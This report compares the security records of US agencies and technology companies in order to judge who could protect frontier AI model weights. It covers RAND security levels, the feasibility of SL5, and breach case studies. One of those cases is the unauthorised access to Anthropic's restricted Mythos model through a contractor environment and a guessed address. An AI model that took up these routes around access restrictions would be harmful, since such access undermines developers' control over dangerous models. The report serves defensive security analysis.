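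Another commenter called the claim that Google kept its models very secure "straightforwardly false", pointing to the level-0 rating that Aschenbrenner had also cited. The rating comes from the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for dangerous AI capabilities. Level 0 meant industry-standard controls, and the next level was roughly RAND's SL3, which implied that Google was then below SL3. The commenter added that surviving some North Korean operation is much easier than surviving every Chinese one, and that many parts of the US government could also survive some North Korean operation. The former employee answered that "industry standard" understated Google's security, because many firms adopt each of these controls halfway while Google does all of them well.

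Neither of them could settle the matter from that document, because a company can do more than the minimum it describes. But the critic's more cautious conclusion, that parts of Google are better at security than parts of the government and that it is hard to give either an overall rating, fits the Board's findings well.

### What Google now promises for model weights

A month after that exchange, Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to the framework. The newest version, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), came out in April and ties each level to a capability that would make a model dangerous to lose.

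| If a model can... | Recommended security |
|---|---|
| Give people with low or medium resources substantial help with weapons of mass destruction | SL2+ |
| Give substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2+ |
| Speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate | SL3 |
| Fully replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at similar cost | SL4 |

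SL2+ is Google's own addition to RAND's scale. It adds to SL2 protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, through measures such as background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and a 24-hour response team. This is stricter than the SL2 that IFP found when it reviewed Google's commitments, but it is not aimed at foreign intelligence services.

Google stops there because it thinks the harm stronger security would do to innovation is probably not justified. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but argues that defenders could use automation too and that society could adapt. It also argues that the people whom a model would help most with weapons of mass destruction are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. This argument leaves out the possibility that a state could steal the model for other purposes and then lose control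 of its copy.

SL4 is the highest level in the framework, and Google recommends it on the understanding that the whole industry must adopt it. Google can also accept a model without the recommended level if it judges the model's security adequate, for example because it matches the protection other companies give similar models. So if competitors protect their models badly, Google can do less and still meet its own policy.

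Under Google's framework, SL3 may add measures to SL2+ that include stopping anyone from gaining access alone. So the published minimum for a model that could help kill large numbers of people does not clearly include the shared control that the former employee admired. Google may use that safeguard anyway, since it notes that its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended levels. But Google does not state in the framework which level it has reached, and outsiders cannot check. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes SL2+ but objects that the policy still relies on Google's internal judgement, with little accountability to anyone else.

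Differences in who needs access could explain why a company protects email superbly and model weights less well. Hardly any Google employee needs to read a customer's mail, so Google can deny access to nearly everyone. Researchers run new code on models every day, and strict controls on that code slow them down. Google's login controls would still stop many thieves from reaching the weights, but they don't prevent people with legitimate access from misusing it. In its policy on that risk, Google weighs security against the speed of research.

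### From Google to the younger developers

Google's record is weak evidence of how well OpenAI or Anthropic protect their assets, because they have had far less time to build defences. They can put some in place faster, though. Hardware login keys are cheap, and Tishbi and colleagues point out that Google and other firms now sell zero trust access as a product. A small company also has fewer old systems to replace.

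AI developers' security depends partly on the companies whose computers they rent. Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon, two of the companies that impressed the Board, while OpenAI has long rented from Microsoft. The Board did not examine how Microsoft protects customers' AI models, so its findings raise concerns about the company's general security habits but do not prove that OpenAI's weights were exposed. Even a good host cannot prevent a developer from giving its own staff too much access.

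Good security also does not spread automatically within a company. In 2021 Microsoft let an employee of a firm it had bought connect a laptop to its corporate network without noticing that hackers had already compromised the laptop. The Board warned large companies that attackers may see their smaller acquisitions as a way in.

The younger developers' published commitments are no stronger than Google's against state attackers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve developers with such policies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither OpenAI's commitments, as IFP read them, nor Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covered top state attackers. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example policy based mainly on the European Union's code of practice, asks for at least SL3 and more for riskier models, though METR does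 not present it as its ideal. Google's SL2+ is below that minimum.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic's approach in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*. He pointed out that ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model up to the threshold for the next standard, ASL-4. A thief could use the most capable of these models to greatly speed up AI research, so a standard that suits the weakest may be far too weak for the strongest. He added that even ASL-4 security, as Anthropic had then defined it, would not hold off a state that made a serious effort. His criticism applies to the policy before Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026.

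## The case that neither can hold off a top state attacker

Supporters of a government role and admirers of Google disagree about whether government agencies or leading technology companies guard secrets better. Some security specialists think the answer matters little for the most valuable models, because a top state attacker would get past either.

### What "state-proof" would mean

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong about how developers should prepare for AI that makes AI research ten times faster, one participant argued that developers would by then need "state proof" security for their weights, and soon afterwards for their research secrets. A pseudonymous critic, who described having left the field of formal security, replied that there is no such thing. The first participant then defined the term to mean that a Chinese effort ranking among that year's three highest-priority cyber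 attacks would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. The participant considered this roughly equivalent to RAND's SL5, but it is stricter, because SL5 requires only that a claim of stopping most such operations be plausible.

The critic thought that no measures, including RAND's, would give even 80 percent protection if the theft were a top priority for the whole Chinese state, short of never creating the model. The critic also thought it unreasonable to expect a file in constant use to stay safe for two years, even against the somewhat smaller effort in the definition.

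One of the critic's reasons was that RAND had left out many standard spying techniques. Another was that formal security levels tend to measure how well an organisation enforces its policy, which can have gaps even when perfectly enforced. The critic also doubted that any developer would accept full isolation or strict control of suppliers. Clients had often asked for a high level of assurance, refused the only measure that could provide it, and then adopted a weaker substitute they treated as equivalent.

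The critic did not name the missing techniques or cite any cases, so this is one experienced person's opinion. But the first participant also didn't claim that any existing system met the definition.

### How long a clean record would have to be

An organisation's record could in principle show whether it meets this definition. If the risk is the same in both years, an 80 percent chance of preventing theft for two years means about an 11 percent chance of theft each year (1 minus the square root of 0.8). For a 90 percent chance of preventing theft, the yearly risk is about 5 percent.

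Now suppose that an organisation has guarded a comparable asset for *n* years and lost nothing. If the true yearly chance of theft was *r*, it had a probability of (1 − *r*)^*n* of getting through all those years by luck. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the risk is lower than *r*, that probability must be 5 percent or less:

(1 − *r*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*)

With the unrounded rates, this takes about 27 years for the 80 percent standard and 57 years for the 90 percent standard. One theft during the period raises these figures to about 44 and 91 years.

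Those years count only if attackers tried equally hard throughout and the defender noticed every theft. If defenders notice only half of thefts, the required time roughly doubles. Years without a serious attack prove nothing about security, and there are probably many of them, because even leading states rarely mount operations of the top class. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, counting all kinds and all targets.

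No AI developer has anywhere near a long enough record without a theft. OpenAI is less than eleven years old, and its early models were worth little to a spy. Google is older, but it lost intellectual property in the Aurora break-in, so its record is less than 17 years long even if it has lost nothing since and every year counts. Many agencies are old enough, but RAND's list of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches includes several American intelligence agencies, alongside Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme. Some secret unit may have a spotless record, but outsiders can't check it, and the unit can't be certain that it noticed every theft.

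Pooling the records of ten similar organisations would cut the wait to about three to six clean years each, but the result would describe their average, and one could be much weaker than the rest. Test attacks could also provide evidence faster. If each test were a full two-year campaign, 14 in a row would have to fail to establish the 80 percent standard, and 29 to establish the 90 percent standard. At RAND's upper figure of $1 billion for a top-class operation, those tests could cost as much as $14 billion and $29 billion respectively.

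This arithmetic means that neither side can show from experience that it would hold off a top state attacker, though it does not prove that both would fail. The argument therefore has to rest on what specialists think of the available defences.

### How far developers are from SL5

Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 if they choose to. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have started on parts of SL4, while some were much further behind. She said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which SL2 rules out. She stressed that these were her own estimates, as developers do not publish this information.

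Her main conclusion was that developers were "not on track to have the optionality" to deploy SL5. Without that option, a company can't adopt SL5 quickly even if it decides that it must, because secure buildings and suitable chips take years to prepare. She also didn't think the government's usual methods would solve the problem, because security clearances take too long, dividing information among small groups would slow research too much, and few engineers would move to a remote desert site.

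*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, likewise predicts that on the default path SL5 will probably arrive too late, after AI systems have begun to automate AI research. Both assessments come from people whose job is to promote SL5, which gives them some reason to stress the shortfall but also a reason to present the goal as reachable.

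The task force's progress since then has so far been only on paper. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues completed a draft standard that is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and to let a developer activate it within six months of deciding to. It covers only the measures that take longest to prepare. Contributors included a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA and security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

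Several parts of the problem remain unsolved. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether anyone can protect a long-distance link between data centres from a leading state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. They also regard reliably detecting malicious material hidden in training data as an open research problem. Today's AI chips fall short too. Some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's main processor, and chipmakers' security designs assume that the attacker has no physical access. Changing a chip's design takes years, so developers have to press manufacturers for stronger protections well in advance.

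The draft builds on the American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence and the Pentagon's requirements for cloud systems with secret data. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may call for an updated version of the room rules, so a developer or agency that followed the existing government rules perfectly might still fall short of SL5.

Lighter government involvement, such as the critical infrastructure status ARI wants for AI, would achieve less. Power grids and water systems already have that status, but RAND notes that, according to US intelligence, several foreign services can penetrate and disrupt parts of that infrastructure. It concludes that the requirements and resources these sectors receive do not reliably protect them from foreign states.

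Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) cites RAND's assessment of SL5 to show how hard the strictest protections would be for one company. The policy therefore replaces an earlier commitment, described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the required protections in place in time. It now sets goals that Anthropic thinks it can reach alone, and separately recommends measures for the whole industry.

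The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite went further in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect the weights of very capable models from state-backed programmes, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of building such models within two years. The employee saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or offering the models only in very limited settings. The old policy also put pressure on staff to conclude that a model had not crossed the threshold, since admitting it had would have forced a pause.

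Anthropic benefits from the conclusion that it shouldn't have to pause, so its word alone does not establish that the task is impossible. Its post makes the narrower claim that a company cannot achieve this protection in two years while also developing models at full speed. A government project with no customers could more easily restrict use of its models, but it would still have to build the facilities and obtain the chips.

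### Why weights in daily use are hard to guard

A weapons design can sit in an encrypted file that a few cleared people open occasionally in a sealed room, but a commercial model makes money by answering customers over the internet all day. RAND points out that this need for constant availability limits how far a company can isolate a model. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, quotes RAND's judgement that protecting models that interact with the internet from the most capable attackers is "currently not feasible."

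Encryption protects a model's weights less well than it protects a stored document. It covers the weights on a disk or in transit, but chips must decrypt them to compute an answer, so the weights of a heavily used model are unencrypted in the memory of many chips at once. The software that trains and runs the model is also large and changes often, and Thiergart argued that each added piece of complexity gives an attacker more to exploit.

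The large size of a model's weights helps the defender. If the weights take up two terabytes and the machines that hold them can send out no more than about 32 kilobytes a second in total, copying all the weights through that connection takes about two years, even if the thief uses all of its capacity. A cap enforced in hardware still works after an intruder has defeated every other defence, as long as the intruder can't tamper with the hardware. Compressing the weights would shorten the time, so a cautious developer would set the cap lower.

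But 32 kilobytes a second is only about 5,000 words of text, and a popular service has to send out far more. The draft standard is therefore meant for training and for models that a company uses internally. It would put the machines that handle weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, and physically limit how fast data can leave. Researchers could not write and run code interactively there, because each program would first need testing and a digital signature. Large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across distant sites. In a 2025 talk, Thiergart left open whether a developer could run finished models at SL5 at all.

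Research secrets lack the protection that large file sizes provide. Thiergart noted that a valuable technique may be only a couple of lines of code, and no practical limit on outgoing data would stop a thief from sending that out.

### What partial protection is worth

Security that can't stop a top state attacker is still useful. Suppose that weak defences give a thief a 50 percent chance of success each year, and better ones cut this to 25 percent. The chance that the weights are still safe after two years rises from 25 percent to about 56 percent. That fails the LessWrong definition, but a delay is valuable if newer models have overtaken the stolen one by the time the thief gets it. Thiergart is confident that developers can at least make attacks much more expensive, and the Foresight Institute's 2026 profile *Lisa Thiergart* describes her task force's aim as raising the probability of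 protection by 2028.

Higher costs also reduce the number of attackers. Because top-class operations are so rare, a developer that can stop the class below is safe from most state operations. But the gain may be smaller than it looks. RAND warns that states reuse tools and access they have already paid for, so another attack costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer. Nevo's IFP proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, also predicts that AI will make weaker attackers more dangerous.

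Comparing agencies with companies is useful if partial protection is valuable. Even if both would lose to a top-priority operation that lasts for years, one might stop far more of the ordinary hacking by states or hold out much longer.

Defenders can also reduce their exposure to attack. If a company keeps a finished model only as a backup, it can store the model encrypted and offline and divide the key among several people. That model is far easier to guard than an office network with thousands of users. The enclaves in the draft standard are an attempt to bring a working model closer to that level of isolation. Isolation can still fail, as the attack on Iran's nuclear programme showed, and a model loses most of its commercial value if few people can use it.

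The critic on LessWrong saw little point in persuading the leading developers to adopt security strict enough to work, because it would practically shut them down and leave the lead to whichever developer refused. The critic preferred to plan for what happens after a theft, but thought developers unlikely to do this either, because they would have to admit that their defences would probably fail.

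## Break-ins from outside: agencies and technology companies compared

Attackers have broken into both agencies and technology companies over the internet many times, and the useful comparison is what they got. The theft of a contact list is little evidence of how well an organization protects the assets it most wants to keep, such as a frontier developer's model weights. The value of the asset therefore matters as much as who attacked and which control failed.

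### Agencies in 2026

In November 2026 Reuters reported a break-in at Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform (Stone and Satter, 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*). Cloud One's applications combine air defence radar data from across North America and track bombs and missiles at more than 200 sites. According to an unnamed source, the intruders used a software flaw to reach the control plane, from which administrators run the whole platform. In theory, that access could have shown them which aircraft were ready to fly. Reuters could not establish who they were or whether they took anything.

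In *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026), another unnamed source told the Associated Press that the breach was a minor nuisance and affected no classified or mission-critical system. Both accounts could be true, since an intruder can reach the controls and do little with them, but neither comes from a published investigation. In 2023 the platform's managers claimed a "100% success rate" in repelling attacks, which, even if true then, did not hold over the next three years.

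In the same week, officials confirmed a break-in to a system that the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency use to analyse publicly available information. According to Outlook India's *CIA Hacked*, which relays The New York Times, the intruders reached only unclassified data. Investigators suspect the intruders used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released in July. Some officials therefore suspected China, but this is weak evidence because anyone can use a public tool.

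Attackers got into at least three FBI systems during the year. In February the bureau noticed intruders in a system that holds court-ordered records of whom suspects phone and contact online. *FBI Warns Congress* (Thomas, 2026) reports that they came in through an outside vendor and that officials suspect China. The system was unclassified, but a foreign intelligence service could use it to learn which of its agents the FBI is watching. In September the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have taken staff members' personal details from the FBI's recruitment website. In November hackers entered the National Crime Information Center, which police across the country use to check warrants and criminal records. A former FBI official quoted in Business Standard's *Hackers reportedly breach US Air Force's flagship cloud computing platform* worried that intruders might make the center's records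 unreliable as well as read them.

In November, the Treasury also took some systems offline at the bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious payments. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* quotes the Treasury's statement that someone had gained access to a "limited subset" of the systems. The Treasury did not say which.

The clearest large exposure of the year was at the Defense Manpower Data Center, the Pentagon's main store of personnel records. Unauthorised users exploited a flaw in a file-sharing system between October 2025 and July 2026, according to Financial Express' *Pentagon security breaches*. The exposed files covered about 3 million people, roughly a twentieth of the centre's records. *Pentagon breach exposes personal data of more than 3 million people* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the centre had to notify millions of service members and relatives. The files included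 Social Security numbers and, according to Federal News Network's *More than 3 million people affected by military data breach* (2026), job specialties, which would help a spy choose whom to approach. The Pentagon has not said whether the intruders downloaded the files.

### Earlier government cases

The federal courts' electronic filing system holds sealed documents, some of which identify informants or describe investigations before any arrest. In August 2025 the courts' administrators announced extra protection for sensitive files after what they called escalating attacks. The New York Times reported evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible, and Politico reported that the intruders had used weaknesses known since a 2020 break-in. Two months before the announcement, a judge who oversees the courts' technology had told Congress that the system was outdated and needed replacing.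 This is one of the worst cases on the government side because the courts knew that the files were valuable and the system was weak.

The break-in at the National Nuclear Security Administration in July 2025 sounds worse but probably did less harm. Chinese hacking groups exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves, and hit hundreds of public and private organisations. The Energy Department said the attack affected a very small number of its systems. The attackers got into office systems, and there were no reports that they had taken classified information such as weapons designs.

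That summer, an unidentified hacker entered the networks of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) through Citrix remote-access software. *Hacker stole sensitive FEMA and border patrol data in months-long breach* (Lyngaas and Cohen, 2025) describes an internal document confirming that the hacker stole data about employees of FEMA and the border agency. Less than two weeks before officials confirmed the theft, the Homeland Security secretary said that no sensitive data had left the department's networks.

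In December 2024 the Treasury told Congress that Chinese state hackers had stolen a key from BeyondTrust, a company whose product lets support staff operate computers remotely. They used it to get into Treasury workstations and read unclassified documents. Press reports said their targets included the office that runs American sanctions. Even that office's unclassified plans are very valuable to a sanctioned government.

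The theft from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), disclosed in 2015, is the best-documented government loss of a highly valuable asset. Intruders took security clearance files on 21.5 million people, along with 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. American officials attributed the theft to China. The intruders used a login stolen from a contractor, and OPM did not then require everyone who logged in remotely to give a second proof of identity. Its inspector general had warned of weak security for years, and in 2014 reported that eleven major systems were running without valid security authorisation. A congressional investigation concluded in 2016 that basic controls could have delayed the theft and might have prevented it.

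### Technology companies

Microsoft's worst recent loss began much as OPM's had. In late 2023 hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service guessed the password of an old test account that required no second proof of identity. The account was linked to a program with far-reaching permissions, which the hackers used to read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft disclosed the break-in in January 2024. In March it said the group had used what it found to reach some of the company's source code. Despite its wealth and its business selling login security, Microsoft had missed the kind of precaution that Congress had faulted OPM for missing eight years earlier.

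F5 makes equipment that directs and filters traffic for many large companies and government agencies. In October 2025 it announced that hackers working for a state had gained long-term access to the network where it develops its products. They took part of its source code and information about flaws that it had not yet fixed. F5 did not name the state or explain in its announcement how the hackers got in. It said it had found no sign that they had altered its software. Information about unfixed flaws is among the most sensitive that a company like F5 holds, because hackers could use it to break into its customers' systems.

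In June 2025, criminals stole much less important data from Google, copying contact details and notes about small and medium-sized business customers from a database hosted by Salesforce. Google linked the theft to a campaign in which callers posed as technical support and persuaded employees to approve a malicious program. Google's own researchers published a warning about the campaign the same month. Hardware login keys do not stop this kind of attack, because the real employee logs in and then grants the program access. Google said the stolen data was mostly public already.

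An intruder got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the intruder had read employees' conversations about the company's technology but had not reached the systems where it builds and stores its models. OpenAI's leaders told staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, later wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign states from stealing its secrets. The research secrets employees discussed on the forum may have been nearly as valuable as the model weights, which the intruder apparently did not reach.

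In 2026, unauthorized users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users because of its skill at hacking. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group on a private chat channel got in on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, by going through a contractor's environment and guessing the model's web address. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member worked for a contractor of Anthropic. The group based its guess on details of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

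The group used the model but did not copy its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. But the arrangement existed to keep the model restricted, and a few hobbyists got around it on the first day. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* lists unauthorised access to restricted models among the reported reasons the White House barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models in June.

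Ma (2026), in *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks*, reports that North Korean hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in October. Binance had every financial reason to protect its money, so the theft suggests that a company can bear the cost of losing an asset and still fail to protect it. The lesson for AI model weights is limited, since a thief can spend stolen cryptocurrency at once and so has an unusually strong motive to take it.

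### The cases side by side

The table below lists the cases on each side by date of disclosure, newest first. It also includes a theft from Britain's Electoral Commission that is relevant to suppliers. The last column gives a judgement of how important the asset was to its owner, regardless of how well the owner protected it.

| Owner, and when the case became public | Attacker | Control that failed | What the attacker got | Among the owner's most valuable assets? |
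|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government** | | | | |
| Air Force, Cloud One (Nov 2026) | Unknown | Software flaw | Unknown | Disputed |
| CIA and two other spy agencies (Nov 2026) | Unknown, China suspected | Not public | Some unclassified data | No |
| FBI, crime database (Nov 2026) | Unknown | Not public | Unknown | Yes |
| Treasury, financial crimes bureau (Nov 2026) | Unknown | Not public | Unknown | Unclear |
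| Pentagon, personnel records (Sept 2026) | Unknown | Flaw in file-sharing system | Access to records on 3 million people | Yes |
| FBI, recruitment site (Sept 2026) | ShinyHunters, by its own claim | Not public | Staff members' personal details | No |
| FBI, surveillance records (March 2026) | China suspected | Vendor's connection | Extent not public | Yes |
| FEMA and border agency (Sept 2025) | Unknown | Remote-access software | Staff data | No |
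| Federal courts (Aug 2025) | Russia, at least in part | Old flaws in filing system | Sealed files, by press accounts | Yes |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (July 2025) | Chinese groups | Flaw in SharePoint | Nothing classified, as far as known | No |
| Treasury (Dec 2024) | Chinese state | Supplier's stolen key | Unclassified documents | Partly |
| UK Electoral Commission (Aug 2023) | Chinese state-linked group | Missing updates, weak passwords | Access to registers of about 40 million voters | Yes |
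| OPM (June 2015) | China | Contractor's login, no second proof | Clearance files on 21.5 million people | Yes |
| **Companies** | | | | |
| Binance (Oct 2026) | North Korea | Not public | $6.3 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic (April 2026) | Small private group | Contractor's access, guessable address | Use of a restricted model | Partly |
| F5 (Oct 2025) | A state | Not public | Source code, unfixed flaws | Yes |
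| Google (Aug 2025) | Criminals | Employee approval of a malicious program | Business contact details | No |
| OpenAI (July 2024) | Private individual, in its view | Not public | Staff discussions of its technology | Partly |
| Microsoft (Jan 2024) | Russian intelligence | Test account with no second proof | Executives' email, some source code | Yes |

Government agencies and technology companies have both lost some of their most valuable assets to foreign states, but in other cases both have kept attackers away from what mattered most. The nuclear agency lost control of some office servers, and Google lost a contact list. Both kept their most sensitive material elsewhere, which suggests that storing it separately works. None of these intrusions is known to have reached a classified system or a model's weights.

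A theft of model weights would resemble the past thefts of valuable files that staff used every day on ordinary networks. Investigators constantly needed the clearance files, as engineers at F5 and Microsoft did their companies' source code. The government's list of losses is longer, but the companies' losses are no easier to excuse. Intelligence services took the source code even though F5 and Microsoft knew it was valuable and employed skilled security staff.

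Organizations don't always protect assets in proportion to their value. OPM did not guard its files as state secrets, although a foreign intelligence service with a complete set could learn who holds clearances and what might compromise them. AI developers could make the same mistake if a model's value rises faster than its protection, for example if a system built for ordinary customers turns out to be able to automate research.

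People using the name ShinyHunters claimed both the 2025 theft from Google and the 2026 theft from the FBI's recruitment site, which allows a rough comparison of the two sides against similar attackers. Neither target lost its most important secrets. But the name covers a loose set of criminals, and the attacks were a year apart, so the comparison is too weak to rank the targets' security.

### When the supplier is the way in

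In seven of the thirteen government cases, the attackers' route is publicly known in enough detail to tell whether an outside company was involved. In six of those, they came through a company's product, connection or login. In the seventh, the break-in at the courts, they mainly exploited software that the government had built itself. Agencies also lose data that companies hold for them. The Russian hackers who broke into Microsoft's email read its correspondence with federal agencies, and in April 2024 the US cyber defence agency, CISA, ordered those agencies to look for exposed passwords and replace them. In 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into officials' email. Many agencies were also victims of the 2020 attack through SolarWinds software.

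The attacks differ too much to blame them all on the technology industry or on careless customers. It is more useful to ask who could have stopped each one.

The security failure in the Treasury case was mostly BeyondTrust's. The Treasury could not protect a key that BeyondTrust held, and it had no way of knowing that someone had stolen the key. But the Treasury had decided which computers BeyondTrust's support tool could reach. Keeping the tool off the computers in its most sensitive offices would have been somewhat less convenient, but it would have reduced the damage.

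The SharePoint flaw was in Microsoft's code, and the company's first fix did not fully work. The first break-ins were Microsoft's failure, because the victims had no working fix to install. But the victims were running SharePoint on their own servers, and the flaw did not affect the version that Microsoft hosts. The Energy Department said its wide use of Microsoft's cloud limited the harm. The incident therefore supports both the complaint that companies sell agencies faulty software and the advice that agencies should let companies run more of their software for them.

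Britain's Electoral Commission was plainly at fault for its break-in. Hackers got into its email server in August 2021 through flaws that Microsoft had fixed months earlier. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, reprimanded the Commission in 2024 for not installing the updates and for weak passwords. OPM was also mainly at fault for its break-in. A contractor lost the password, but requiring a second proof of identity would probably have made it useless.

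The FEMA case is still in dispute. The Homeland Security secretary dismissed about two dozen of the agency's technology staff, blaming severe lapses, but longtime officials told CNN that the dismissed leaders were highly competent. Citrix and FEMA may share the fault for the theft, or it may lie mostly with one of them.

At Cloud One, responsibility is even harder to assign. The platform combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent company. The contractor SAIC managed it until another contractor, Leidos, took over in 2026. Nobody has said publicly who made the faulty software or who should have updated it. A national AI project would also involve many private firms, so responsibility could be hard to assign there too.

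Customers of cloud services can make many mistakes, since they control who may log in and must check that the provider meets the contract. In *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined eight cloud systems at four agencies, including the State Department, and found that only three had fully put three key practices in place.

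The same standard has to apply to companies. Google chose to keep customer data with Salesforce, and thieves took it without needing a flaw in Salesforce's software, so Google was responsible for the loss. Anthropic chose the contractor whose environment exposed Mythos. BeyondTrust traced the theft of its key to a flaw in another company's software, so anyone who excuses the Treasury because of its supplier has to excuse BeyondTrust too. A fairer rule holds each organisation responsible for the access it gives its suppliers, and each supplier responsible for the flaws it ships. Under that rule the companies' record gets worse, because attackers reached so many agencies through their products and services, but the agencies are still responsible for late updates and weak logins.

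### Limits of the comparison

The list has thirteen government cases and six from companies, but it is a selection of prominent cases, and there are far more agencies than leading technology companies. The counts therefore don't show that agencies are twice as easy to break into. Nobody has published a count of failed attacks on either side, so success rates can't be calculated. The OpenAI case became public more than a year after it happened, and only because people who knew about it talked to a newspaper.

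The public also doesn't know how the attackers got in for four of the government cases and three of the company ones. Most accounts of the November break-ins rely on anonymous officials and are only days or weeks old, so estimates of the damage may change substantially. The people who attacked Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have been amateurs or individuals, while many of the agencies faced intelligence services. If a few hobbyists could reach a restricted model, an intelligence service probably could have too. But no AI developer has publicly described an attempt by a determined state to get its weights, so the table doesn't show how any of them would fare against one.

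### What official audits found

Audits avoid some of these problems because auditors look for weaknesses whether or not anyone has exploited them. The audits mostly cover civilian agencies, and the latest results are poor.

In December 2024 CISA ordered civilian agencies to adopt a set of secure settings for their cloud services, including a second proof of identity at login and a block on outdated login methods. ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements* summarises an audit by the Homeland Security inspector general, who found that 88 of 102 agencies missed the June 2025 deadline. Forty had not submitted a complete list of their cloud accounts on time. SC Media's *Federal agencies fail to meet cloud security directive deadline* reports that 76 per cent were still not complying in February 2026.

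Starks (2026) reports in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that the inspector general attributes the failures to CISA's lack of power to make agencies obey. This weakens one argument for a government role, because advocates count the power to compel among the state's main advantages, and the state's own cyber defence agency cannot make other agencies change their login settings. Congress could give an AI security agency stronger powers over companies, though it has not given CISA similar powers over the government.

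The White House told agencies to meet a set of goals for zero trust, the design Google uses, by the end of September 2024. In November 2026, GAO's *Cybersecurity* reported on the plans of 22 large civilian agencies and found that only five agencies had fully followed the federal guidance it checked. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, the other 17 had gaps such as incomplete lists of what they needed to protect, unclear responsibilities, and too little documentation of how well they protected their most valuable systems. GAO made 40 recommendations.

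The GAO finding reported in Bracken's 2026 article, *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, concerns agencies' plans, not whether their defences work. An agency's controls can be better or worse than its plan. The Department of Veterans Affairs was among the five with complete plans, yet FedScoop's *VA fails watchdog FISMA audit on IT security, but agency disagrees* describes an audit of its security in fiscal 2025 that found accounts still open after their holders had left, outdated operating systems, and insufficient background checks for some higher-risk jobs. The department rejected the findings and all 19 recommendations, saying that the auditors had taken a snapshot and overlooked controls already in place.

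CISA's figures are more positive. One of its officials, Greg Bird, said in November that 90 per cent of the large agencies had begun introducing zero trust and were well on their way. This is compatible with GAO's findings, because an agency can begin long before its systems become harder to break into. Google also took several years to put most of the basics in place, so agencies aren't unusual in being slow, but they started about a decade later.

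The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires a yearly evaluation of every agency's security. Inspectors general rate each agency on a five-level scale, where level 4 counts as effective. The tax service holds financial records on most American adults. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Rates IRS Cybersecurity Not Effective for FY 2026* reports that six of the seven systems auditors sampled there had critical flaws left unrepaired after the 30-day limit, and two of seven high-value systems lacked software to detect intruders. But 93 per cent of the tax service's systems met the standard for phishing-resistant logins, and its incident response received the top rating. FedScoop reported that auditors found the Small Business Administration below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas for fiscal 2025, but gave it the top rating in the tenth, incident response.

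Government-wide totals are older. FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’* reports GAO's finding that 18 of 23 large agencies had ineffective security programmes in 2021 and 15 in 2022. Cooper's *Latest FISMA Report Shows Increase in Cyber Incident Reports in FY 2023* (2024) covers the White House's yearly report to Congress on FISMA, and notes that agencies reported nearly 10 per cent more incidents that year. That could mean more attacks or better reporting. It is more telling that many agencies have not finished the basic task of listing what is on their networks. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that only seven of 22 agencies had met every requirement for an inventory of devices such as building controls and laboratory equipment, two years after the deadline for the first version.

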